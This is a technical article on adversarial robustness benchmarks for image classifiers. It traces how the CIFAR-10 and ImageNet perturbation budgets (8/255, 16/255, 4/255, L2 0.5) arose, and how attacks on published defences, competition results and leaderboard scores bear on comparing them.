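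The value spread quickly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine papers accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018 that claimed, without proof, robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Six of the nine were tested on CIFAR-10, and five of those six at an L-infinity budget of 0.031, which is 8/255 rounded to three decimals. The paper by Mądry and colleagues was among the five.

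Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence within the norm and budget that its authors had chosen. They remarked that invisible changes that exceed a defence's budget can often fool it, but only an attack within the budget proves its authors wrong.

| Defence | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy under their attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 5% |
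| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 9% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (L-infinity) | 15% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (L2) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 0% |
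| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (L2) | 55% |

The L2 budgets in the table are averages per pixel value, so they cannot be compared with an ordinary L2 budget such as 0.5. The ImageNet attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker had to make the model predict a randomly chosen wrong label.

Seven of the nine methods, all except the two forms of adversarial training, relied on hiding useful gradients from the attacker, which Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, which makes the gradient zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the network forward with the real encoding but computed approximate gradients as if the encoding rose smoothly. The defence had kept 50%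 accuracy at 0.031 against an attack its designers built for it, but the new attack reduced accuracy to 1% at 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

Stochastic activation pruning switches off randomly chosen units at test time, so a gradient computed on one random draw may not help on the next. The original evaluation used a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step, and accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031 (about 8/255).

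The shared budget made these defences directly comparable. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up images before classification, had claimed 46% accuracy at 0.031 without adversarial training, matching the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported with it. Under a proper attack, its accuracy was 9%, compared with 47% for the adversarially trained network. Since the dataset, norm and budget were the same, the gap had to come from the defences or their training.

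Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had an even higher claimed accuracy of 80%. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below adversarial training alone. They attributed the loss to the use of a weak attack in training, which did not make the network robust to a stronger one. If each paper had used a different budget, it would have been much harder to show that adding the encoding made adversarial training less effective.

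Cascade adversarial training, the exception at 0.015, trains a second network partly on examples computed against a first. It scored 15%, close to the accuracy originally reported for it. This is worse than the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' method scored at 0.031, because robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. If cascade adversarial training had scored 60%, the two figures would not have shown which method was more robust. Athalye and colleagues allowed a direct comparison by also reporting the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' method at 0.015, which was over 70%.

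They also advised authors to make specific, testable claims that state the accuracy, the norm, the budget and the attacker's access. Their example claim uses a budget of 0.031.

### 8/255 and 0.031

Some researchers used the rounded value 0.031 as the actual limit in their code. On the 0 to 255 scale, 0.031 is 7.905. Both 8/255 (0.03137) and 8/256 (0.03125) round to 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues describe it as corresponding to 8/256. One widely used example of code with the rounded limit is TRADES, a 2019 training method by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues that balances clean accuracy against robustness with an adjustable weight. Notes on the RobustBench leaderboard still identify entries that use 0.031 instead of 8/255.

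The difference is about 1.2% of the budget. The adversarial training figures above give a rough estimate of its effect. Accuracy falls from over 70% at 0.015 to 47% at 0.031, a loss of at least 1.4 points for each 0.001, so a difference of 0.00037 would change robust accuracy by about half a point. That is too small to make a broken defence look effective, but it could change the ranking of two good ones.

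Rounding 8/255 down to 0.031, or 7.905 grey levels, would matter more if an attacker had to save the altered picture as an ordinary 8-bit file. Changes would then have to be whole grey levels, so the limit would be 7. Researchers usually pass unrounded pixel values straight to the network, so the attacker keeps nearly all of the budget.

### The DEEPSEC dispute

By 2019 researchers were criticising one another for departing from the convention. Ling, Ji and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, at that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Their CIFAR-10 experiments included L-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, objected that these were about three and six times what researchers typically studied. He cited Mądry and colleagues and the ICLR study, which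 he had co-written, as evidence of the typical value.

He also cited the requirement that the true label must not change, which DEEPSEC's budgets of 0.5 and 0.6 plainly fail. At 0.6 an attacker can go past solid grey and produce a faint version of a different image. This argument rules out the largest budgets, but 0.1 fails the requirement only if people can no longer recognise the picture, and the published critique includes no experiment to test this.

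In an unfinished draft of the critique, Carlini wrote that people often find it difficult to classify CIFAR-10 images with noise of size 0.1, and that he knew of no other work on CIFAR-10 robustness with a bound that high. The draft has no data on how well people classify such images either, and the published version leaves out both remarks.

The DEEPSEC team replied that Goodfellow and colleagues had used 0.1 on CIFAR-10 in 2014, three years before the work Carlini cited, in which networks were trained at 8/255. They had a point, because no organization had set a budget for CIFAR-10 and the paper that made 8/255 popular gave no reason for it.

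But preprocessing weakens this precedent, because the 2014 value applied to images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 after preprocessing. Raw CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. If the preprocessing only rescaled them, 0.1 would correspond to about 0.05, or 13/255, which is more than 8/255 but only half of DEEPSEC's 0.1. The precedent also doesn't support 0.2, 0.5 or 0.6.

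The budget was only one of Carlini's complaints, and probably not the most serious. DEEPSEC computed its attacks on undefended networks and replayed them on defended ones, which can overstate robustness. In the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues, a defended network kept 86.0% accuracy against perturbations computed on an undefended copy, but only 45.8% against a direct attack. DEEPSEC also averaged results over L-infinity, L2 and L0 attacks, and Carlini pointed out that no real attacker would choose a norm at random. In one of its tables, an MNIST attack succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, which should be impossible because every perturbation allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.6.

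He also objected that DEEPSEC tested defences outside their stated threat models, for example by running L0 and L1 attacks on networks trained only for small L-infinity changes. He would allow such tests if authors said explicitly when they were running one. By that standard, a result at 0.1 on CIFAR-10 is legitimate as long as nobody reads it as refuting a claim made at 0.031.

Carlini had the better case on comparability. A platform meant to compare defences should test them at a budget where other results exist, and by 2019 most CIFAR-10 results under the L-infinity norm were at 8/255 or close to it. His evidence that 0.1 was too large in itself was much weaker and relied mainly on what others had done.

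### How far apart the classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the L-infinity distance between the two closest images with different labels. This distance bears on one sense in which 8/255 could be too large. If it is less than twice epsilon, the balls of radius epsilon around the two images overlap. An attacker can then turn both into the same picture, and any classifier must get at least one of them wrong.

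On CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, and the closest test and training images from different classes were 0.220 apart. Twice the usual budget is only 0.063, so the perturbation balls around images of different classes are far from touching. On MNIST, the closest training pair was 0.737 apart and twice the budget of 0.3 is 0.6, so the gap is proportionally smaller.

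Separation of this kind guarantees that a perfectly robust classifier exists for those images. Give each input the label of the nearest image in the dataset. Suppose an attacker moves an image x to x', a distance of at most ε, and let z be any image of another class. Then

$$\|x'-z\|_\infty \;\ge\; \|x-z\|_\infty - \|x-x'\|_\infty \;>\; 2\varepsilon - \varepsilon = \varepsilon$$

The altered image is within ε of the original and more than ε from every image of another class, so its nearest neighbour always has the right label. Yang and colleagues proved a version of this for functions whose output changes slowly around each image, and concluded that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on these datasets.

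However, this classifier needs the correct label of every image it will classify, and a real one has only the training images. An unseen photograph of a cat may well be closer, pixel by pixel, to a training photograph of a dog with a similar background than to any training photograph of a cat. The nearest-neighbour rule then mislabels it even without an attack. Separation also doesn't show how to find a robust classifier with gradient descent, or how many images that would take.

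Yang and colleagues therefore blamed the training methods for the gap between theory and practice. Some methods failed to make the network's output change slowly enough around each image. Others did so on the training set but generalised poorly, like the wide network of 2017, which fitted its attacked training images but failed on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, improved generalisation in their experiments.

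The distances cover only the images in the dataset, and a larger collection would probably contain closer pairs. They also allow a wide range of budgets. DEEPSEC's disputed 0.1 passes the test, since twice that is 0.2, just below 0.212. Even a budget of 0.2, which fails, might force a classifier to get only a few images wrong if few pairs are that close. Images that don't overlap in this sense may still be hard for a person to recognise, so the measurement shows that robustness at 8/255 is achievable in principle but gives no reason to prefer that budget to 4/255 or 16/255.

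## ImageNet: from 16/255 to 4/255

The first ImageNet budget, the 0.007 used in the panda example, was about one grey level. By 2016 researchers at Google were training and testing ImageNet networks at up to 16 grey levels, and 16/255 remained a common budget for defences until 2019, when many of the people who trained them moved to 4/255. They seem to have moved because training at 16/255 took a lot of compute, and because the defences with the best results at that budget had mostly been tested against targeted attacks, which are harder to carry out because they must produce one particular wrong label. The visibility of the perturbations seems to have had little to do with the move.

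### One-step training at up to 16

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio extended adversarial training from small datasets to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3, a Google image network, on 50 machines and replaced half the images in each batch with adversarial ones. Each adversarial image had its own random budget between 0 and 16, with small values more likely. They varied the budget because a network trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that value. Their description of the procedure gives no reason for stopping at 16.

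The training attack was a single step, like FGSM, that moved the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. The tests used the same attack and a version that took many steps of one grey level each, up to 20 steps at a budget of 16.

| Attack towards the least likely class | Training | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
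| One step | adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps | ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Many steps | adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by less than a point and gave high accuracy against one-step attacks. But that accuracy was slightly higher at a budget of 8 than at 2, and true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so the network had probably learned to handle one-step perturbations in particular. Against multi-step attacks, it was 5.8 points more accurate than the ordinary network at 2 but only 0.8 points more accurate at 16. Kurakin and his co-authors also tried training on multi-step attacks, found no benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

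So 16/255 began as the top of a range, at a point where no known defence withstood a strong attack.

### The NeurIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain then organised a competition for the 2017 NeurIPS conference (NIPS at the time). *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes it. Teams submitted programs in three tracks: untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Attackers had to fool classifiers they had never seen, so the competition mainly tested transfer attacks.

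The organisers collected 5,000 new ImageNet-style images and kept them secret. They split the images into batches of 100 and drew a budget for each batch at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper on a later competition, describes the limit as any whole number from 4 to 16, but the organisers' pseudocode has only the four values. The paper also says the limit was meant to keep the distortions imperceptible, which implies that even 16/255 was considered too small to notice.

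Every attack ran on every image, and every defence then classified all the results. If A is the set of attacks, N the number of images and y_k the true label of image I_k, the score of a defence d was

$$\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if the defence gives the right label and 0 otherwise, so the score is an average over attacks. After the competition, the organisers also computed each defence's accuracy against the attack that lowered it most.

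| Rank among 107 defences | Team | Average over attacks | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TsAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The averages overstate how robust the leading defences were, because many of the attacks were weak. An actual attacker would use whichever attack worked best, and by that measure the team in 24th place would have won. The 95.3% figure also mixes results from four budgets. The baseline was a network from *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, whose training images included perturbations computed on other networks.

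TsAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won both attack tracks as well. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes its method. The attack keeps a running total of the gradients from earlier steps and follows the sign of that total, which stops the perturbation from overfitting to one network. The team also attacked several networks at once. Its untargeted attack fooled the defences 78.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' FGSM baseline.

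### What became of the winning defences

TsAIL's defence used a second network to estimate the adversarial noise and subtract it before classification. The team trained this denoiser to make the cleaned image produce nearly the same internal features as the original, because small errors left in the pixels can grow as they pass through a classifier. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the training images came from 14 kinds of attack, all at a budget of 16.

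Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the denoiser and classifier together with ordinary PGD. Accuracy fell to 0% at 4/255, which they noted was a stricter limit than the original defence paper had used. They could also make the classifier assign any label they chose to every image. The denoiser's designers had claimed robustness only against attackers unaware of the defence, so the result didn't strictly contradict them. Athalye and Carlini argued that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place.

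The runner-up randomly resized each image and padded it with zeros, so that an attacker could not predict the exact input to the classifier. Its designers' strongest attack left 32.8% of the images correctly classified. They dismissed a stronger attack, which would account for many more of the random choices, as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack in their study of nine defences and reduced accuracy to 0% with a budget of 0.031, half the largest budget in the competition.

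### Logit pairing

Mądry and colleagues had trained robust networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but in early 2018 it was still unclear whether their method would work on ImageNet. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tried it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, with 50 GPUs contributing to each update, and training took about six days. They trained on a mix of clean and attacked images, using only targeted attacks. Under targeted attacks of up to 16/255 with full access to its weights, the network's accuracy was 3.9%.

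They then added a penalty based on logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. In the formula below, J is the usual adversarial training loss over a batch of m images, x̃ is the attacked version of x, f gives the logits, L is a squared distance and λ sets the weight of the penalty:

$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\left(f(x^{(i)}),\, f(\tilde{x}^{(i)})\right)$$

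Ordinary adversarial training only trains the network to give both images the right label. The penalty also trains it to give them similar scores on all 1,000 classes. Kannan and her co-authors reported 27.9% accuracy with the penalty, the lowest result across eight kinds of attack, each with at most ten steps.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, kept the same budget and the targeted setting but ran the attack for longer. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the published evaluation code lowered accuracy considerably. Their own version of PGD, run for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong label on 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

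Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit pairing sometimes made the surface bumpier, so an attack needed more steps to succeed. Ten steps were too few to show that it still could. Kannan and her co-authors accepted this result for the networks they had released, but said that the 27.9% came from different, unreleased ones, which Engstrom and colleagues had not tested.

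### Feature denoising

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) kept the 16/255 budget and targeted attacks but used far more computation. They trained only on adversarial images, each made with 30 steps of PGD at a step size of one grey level. Training their larger network, a ResNet-152, took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs. They also added blocks that smooth the network's internal features, mainly by replacing each value with a weighted average of values elsewhere in the image.

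| Network or method, at 16/255 with targeted attacks | Attack steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Kannan and colleagues | up to 10 | 3.9% |
| Logit pairing, as claimed | up to 10 | 27.9% |
| Logit pairing, as measured by Engstrom and colleagues | up to 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Adversarial training, Xie and colleagues | 10 | 52.5% |
| Adversarial training, Xie and colleagues | 2,000 | 39.2% |
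| The same with feature denoising | 10 | 55.7% |
| The same with feature denoising | 2,000 | 42.6% |

The abstract compares 55.7% accuracy under attack with the 27.9% claimed for logit pairing. Most of that gain came from better adversarial training, since the network without denoising blocks already reached 52.5%, and denoising added about three points. Clean accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 79.1% for the same design trained on clean images.

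These results also show that networks can do much better at 16/255 than the earlier failures suggested. Kannan and her co-authors had obtained only 3.9% from adversarial training at the same budget. Xie and colleagues got more than ten times as much with a different network, more attack steps in training and no clean images.

They also tested transfer attacks at 32/255, twice their training budget. An image counted as correct only if the network withstood all five best attacks from the 2017 competition. The winning defense from 2017 scored 0.04% under this rule, while their ResNet-152 with denoising blocks throughout scored 49.5%. A similar network won the 2018 CAAD competition, also at 32/255, with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attacks. Only one other team exceeded 10%.

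### One target among a thousand classes

With a budget of 16/255, an untargeted attack on a photograph of a German shepherd succeeds if any image within the budget gets any of the 999 wrong labels. The easiest is probably another large dog, such as a Doberman, because the network already gives similar breeds fairly high scores. A targeted attack has to produce a specific label that the tester has drawn at random, such as "space heater". ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds, but a random target is another dog only about one time in nine. The rest of the time, the attacker has to make the network classify a dog as something quite different.

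A classifier could therefore withstand the push towards "space heater" at 16/255 and still fail on "Doberman" at 2/255. Kannan et al. and Xie et al. counted any wrong label as an error, including labels the attacker wasn't aiming for. That makes the test somewhat stricter, but the attack still uses its whole budget to push the image towards one distant class.

The competition gives a rough idea of the difference between targeted and untargeted attacks. TsAIL's targeted attack produced its chosen label 40.2% of the time, about half the success rate of its untargeted attack. Every targeted attack had at least one defence it never beat.

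To support using targeted attacks, Kannan and colleagues cited an argument by Athalye and colleagues that an attack on ImageNet should be able to produce an arbitrary label, since confusing two similar breeds may not be a meaningful error. But that argument was about judging attacks, and Athalye and colleagues added that claiming robustness to untargeted attacks is harder for a defender. Targeted attacks are an easier test for a defence because the attacker has a harder goal, and Engstrom and colleagues made this objection to logit pairing.

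### The move to 4/255

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi et al., 2019) greatly reduced the computation needed for adversarial training. Each step of PGD normally requires a full backward pass through the network to compute the gradient for the image. Free training uses the same pass to compute the gradient for the weights as well, and repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation can grow. Each ResNet-50 took less than 50 hours to train on what the paper calls a modest setup.

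The algorithm was designed for untargeted attacks, and the paper considers budgets of 2 and 4. Even the smaller budget was a severe test when the attack was strong. An untargeted PGD attack of 50 steps at 2 left an ordinary network with about 0.05% accuracy. Kurakin and his co-authors had measured 31.4% for an ordinary network at that budget in 2016, but their untargeted attack had taken only two or three steps. By 2018 other researchers had used untargeted attacks at 2 to reduce the accuracy of the winning denoiser and the runner-up's random resizing to below 1%.

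Free training kept about 43% accuracy at 2/255. At 4/255, a ResNet-50 trained this way had 60.2% clean accuracy and 31.8% under an untargeted attack of 100 steps. The feature denoising network had a higher accuracy of 42.6% at 16/255, but under a targeted attack, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Qin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), used both 4/255 and 16/255. Their method penalises a network if its loss curves too much within the ball, because a few attack steps approximate the worst case well when the loss is nearly linear. They claimed the best ImageNet result at 4/255 and training five times as fast. They could compare with published networks at 16/255 but had to train their own versions of the earlier methods at 4/255.

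Other papers then borrowed the setting. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019), on searching for robust network designs, explains that adversarial training on ImageNet had required hundreds of graphics processors for several days. It therefore uses free training and, with it, untargeted attacks and a budget of 4/255. In 2020 Eric Wong and colleagues published an even cheaper recipe, a single FGSM step from a random starting point, with results at 2/255 and 4/255. The same year Hadi Salman and colleagues released robust ImageNet networks as part of a study of whether such networks are better starting points for other tasks. Croce and colleagues list accuracies for these networks at 4/255 under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks:

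| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, Wong and colleagues | 55.6% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-18, Salman and colleagues | 52.9% | 25.3% |
| ResNet-50, Salman and colleagues | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50, Salman and colleagues | 68.5% | 38.1% |

A researcher could now download a robust network, compare a new method with it and train the new method on ordinary equipment, as long as the budget was 4/255. Much the same had happened with 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

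### Stated and practical reasons

The main reason Shafahi and colleagues give is that they found it difficult to train robust networks at a large epsilon, and they cite the limited success of Kannan and her co-authors. Croce and colleagues require that images keep their true labels, but that can't explain choosing 4/255 over 16/255. If the competition's perturbations were imperceptible, 16/255 also meets this requirement.

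Compute matters more, though its connection with epsilon is indirect. A PGD step takes the same time whatever the budget, but a larger ball needs more or longer steps to search. Xie and colleagues took 30 steps of 1/255 to cover a budget of 16/255. Methods that save compute by taking very few steps soon stop working at larger budgets.

*Fast Propagation is Better* (2023), which proposes another fast training method, tested free training at three budgets. Under an untargeted 50-step attack, accuracy was 48.3% at 2/255, 33.1% at 4/255 and 12.9% at 8/255. Clean accuracy fell from 68.4% at 2/255 to 52.1% at 8/255. The attack's length also made a large difference at 8/255, where accuracy was 19.5% under a ten-step attack. A lab with modest equipment would have had very little robustness to report at 8/255, and presumably less at 16/255.

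Even 4/255 was close to the limit for the methods that use the least compute. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), one-step training from a random start gave a ResNet-50 43.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255. At 4/255, the same procedure gave 66.8% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The network had apparently learned to resist only the one-step attack, as in 2016. Wong and colleagues' released network did not fail in this way, so the outcome depends on details of the training.

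Those details also limit how much we can conclude from a small difference between methods. *Fast Propagation is Better* reports 33.1% accuracy for free training at 4/255 under a 50-step attack, while *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* reports 25.5%.

ImageNet papers did not all adopt 4/255 at once. *Adversarial Concurrent Training* (2020) uses 2/255, citing earlier work on untargeted attacks. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) trains and tests at 8/255 in its main experiments and covers 2/255 and 4/255 in an appendix as small perturbations. At 4/255, its method correctly classified 36.1% of images under a 50-step attack.

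### Different image sizes and the latest scores

ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, and networks differ in the size they accept. RobustBench lets whoever submits a network specify how to resize and crop the photographs, for example by shrinking the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeping the central 224 by 224. The attack can then change each pixel value of the resulting image by at most 4/255, whatever the resolution.

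However, the test differs slightly between networks that take different image sizes. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values and a 299 by 299 image has 268,203, so the attacker can change nearly 80% more values in the larger one. This difference matters more when the budget is an L2 distance.

Resizing alone can also affect a ranking. In May 2022, Croce and colleagues removed an unnecessary resizing step from a separate ImageNet test, which uses corruptions such as fog instead of attacks. The top two places changed as a result.

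In May 2026, the two highest robust accuracies at 4/255 among RobustBench's downloadable ImageNet networks were 59.68% and 59.56%. Both networks are versions of Swin-L, a large transformer, and come from 2023 papers. Their clean accuracies were 78.6% and 78.9%, higher than that of the ordinary ResNet-50 in the same list. The best network from Salman and colleagues in 2020 had 38.1% robust accuracy, so the top score has risen by more than 21 points. Both the networks and the training methods have changed, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

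The gap between the top two is very small. RobustBench's example command for ImageNet tests 5,000 images, and the listed scores are all multiples of 0.02%, which is consistent with that number. If the scores were measured on 5,000 images, first and second place are six images apart.

### Why transfer attacks stayed at 16/255

Researchers who study transfer attacks mostly kept the competition's maximum budget of 16/255, along with its images and the well-known defences it had used as targets. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), for instance, proposes randomly resizing and padding the image during the attack. It repeats the competition's procedure, including the random draw from four budgets, and reports an average success rate of 73.0%, compared with 66.4% for TsAIL's winning attack.

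The larger budget is also useful for this kind of research, although that may not be why people chose it. Perturbations computed for one network lose much of their effect on another. When Kannan and colleagues tested defences at up to 16/255, one from Tramèr and colleagues kept 47.1% accuracy under transfer attacks but only 1.3% when the attacker had its weights. At 4/255, many transfer attacks would probably fail on most images, making it hard to tell a better attack from a worse one. People who study attacks also don't need to train robust networks, so the difficulties that pushed defenders towards 4/255 hardly affected them.

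Comparing results from the two groups is risky because a larger budget doesn't always mean a harder test. The winning denoiser of 2017 averaged 95.3% against transfer attacks at budgets of up to 16/255, but scored 0% at 4/255 against an attacker who knew its weights. Robustness at 16/255 implies robustness at 4/255 only if the attacker's knowledge and goal stay the same.

Conversely, a transfer attack at 16/255 that fools a network trained at 4/255 is no evidence against the network's claimed accuracy, since the attacker has changed pixels by up to four times the stated limit. Success rates for transfer attacks are also often averages. The 73.0% is an average over three top defences from the competition, two adversarially trained networks and one ordinary network, at four budgets, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the robust accuracy of any of them.

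## The L2 budget of 0.5 and how budgets scale with image size

An L-infinity budget of 4/255 lets each value change by up to four grey levels in an image of any size, but the change an L2 budget allows per value depends on how many values the image has. The usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. It became standard later than 8/255, and the early papers that used it gave no more reason for it than papers had given for 8/255.

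### From 0.314 to 0.5

In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues used an L2 budget of 0.314, or 80/255, on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 1 on restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that merges similar classes into a few broad ones such as dog, bird and fish. They list these values without explaining them.

By June 2019, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues had trained a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.5, using seven PGD steps of 0.1, for *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They called 0.5 "relatively standard", which implies earlier use, but they cite no example. Four of the six authors had also worked on the 2018 paper, so largely the same group had moved from 0.314 to 0.5 in about a year.

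Their paper was about using robust classifiers to generate and edit pictures, not about defences. They altered an image until the classifier gave a chosen class a high score. The exact training budget hardly mattered for this, and they report that a CIFAR-10 network trained at 1.0 gave almost the same results.

In 2020 Rice, Wong and Kolter gave the L2 budget as 128/255 in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, which is about 0.502, or 0.4% more than 0.5. RobustBench, launched the same year, set the budget at 0.5. People may have settled on half the pixel range because it is a round number whether pixels run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255.

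An L2 budget of 0.5 is at least small enough to leave an image's true label unchanged. Tsipras and colleagues allowed an L2 change of 4.7 on CIFAR-10, about nine times as large, to produce images that visibly took on features of another class, and they noted that changes of this size could truly alter the class. But a budget of 1.0 would probably also leave the label unchanged, so this isn't a reason to choose 0.5 in particular.

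Croce and colleagues list L2 scores only for CIFAR-10. In May 2026 the highest score among their downloadable networks was 84.97%, with a clean accuracy of 95.54%. That network comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang and colleagues, February 2023), while the leading L-infinity network on CIFAR-10 is from 2024. The L2 list has 20 robust networks, compared with 75 on the L-infinity list, so the L2 record may be older partly because it has had less competition.

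### What 0.5 allows on a CIFAR-10 image

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, the squares of the changes to these values can add up to no more than 0.25, so an attacker who changes k of them by the same amount can change each by up to 0.5/√k.

| Values changed | Largest equal change under L2 0.5, in grey levels | Largest change under L-infinity 8/255, in grey levels |
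|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127.5 | 8 |
| 3 (one whole pixel) | 73.6 | 8 |
| 100 | 12.8 | 8 |
| 254 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 3,072 (the whole image) | 2.3 | 8 |

Under the L2 budget, the attacker can move one colour value by half its range, 16 times what the L-infinity budget allows. Under the L-infinity budget, the attacker can move all 3,072 values by 8 levels, which has an L2 length of

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74$$

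This is about 3.5 times the L2 budget, so each set includes perturbations that the other excludes.

The two norms do limit each other. For any perturbation δ of an image with d values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

A network that withstands every L2 perturbation of up to 0.5 also withstands every L-infinity perturbation of up to 2.3/255, because these all fit inside the L2 ball. Robustness to L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255 guarantees robustness only to L2 perturbations of up to 8/255, or 0.031, which is a sixteenth of the standard L2 budget. To include the whole L2 ball, an L-infinity budget would have to be 0.5, which would let an attacker turn every image a uniform grey.

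### Which budget is harder

The answer depends on how a network's sensitivity is distributed over the image. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give an estimate for small perturbations. Let ∂ₓL be the gradient of the loss, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each pixel value. The strongest attack within an Lp budget ε raises the loss by about

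$$\varepsilon\,\|\partial_x L\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

For an L-infinity attack, q is 1, so the increase is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. An FGSM step achieves this increase. For an L2 attack, q is 2, and the increase is ε times the gradient's Euclidean length. The best L2 attack changes each pixel value in proportion to its influence on the loss.

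If all 3,072 input values have equal influence on the loss, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries is √3072, or 55.4, times the gradient's length, and an attack at 8/255 raises the loss 3.5 times as much as one at L2 0.5. If a single value has all the influence, the sum equals the length, and the L2 attack raises the loss 16 times as much as the 8/255 attack. The two attacks are equally strong when the influence is spread evenly over about 254 values.

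Real networks seem to be closer to the first case. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 by several methods and found that the ratio of the gradient's sum to its length stayed almost constant. They point out that this would follow if the entries were uncorrelated and had similar variance. If the entries were also normally distributed, a budget of 8/255 would do nearly three times as much damage as an L2 budget of 0.5.

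They also proposed a rule for converting budgets between norms:

$$\varepsilon_p = \varepsilon_\infty\, d^{1/p}$$

Under this rule, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an L2 budget of 1.74, and L2 0.5 corresponds to 2.3/255. L2 and L-infinity training gave nearly the same accuracy and vulnerability when their budgets were matched in this way. The tests used changes of only 0.5% of the pixel range, or 1.3/255, so the agreement may not hold at 8/255, where the linear estimate is less reliable.

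The scores on RobustBench also suggest that 0.5 is the milder budget. Two separately trained networks of the same design by Wang and colleagues scored 84.97% at L2 0.5 and 70.69% at 8/255. A ResNet-50 from the 2019 Robustness library, a collection of training code and networks, scored 69.24% in its L2 version and 49.25% in its L-infinity version.

These gaps, including the 14 points between the two networks by Wang and colleagues, depend on two budgets that people chose separately. They don't show that networks withstand L2 attacks more easily in general. At an L2 budget of 1.74, the ball includes every perturbation allowed at 8/255, so a network's true robust accuracy there can't be higher than at 8/255. A paper that reports 80% at L2 0.5 therefore hasn't made more progress than one that reports 70% at 8/255.

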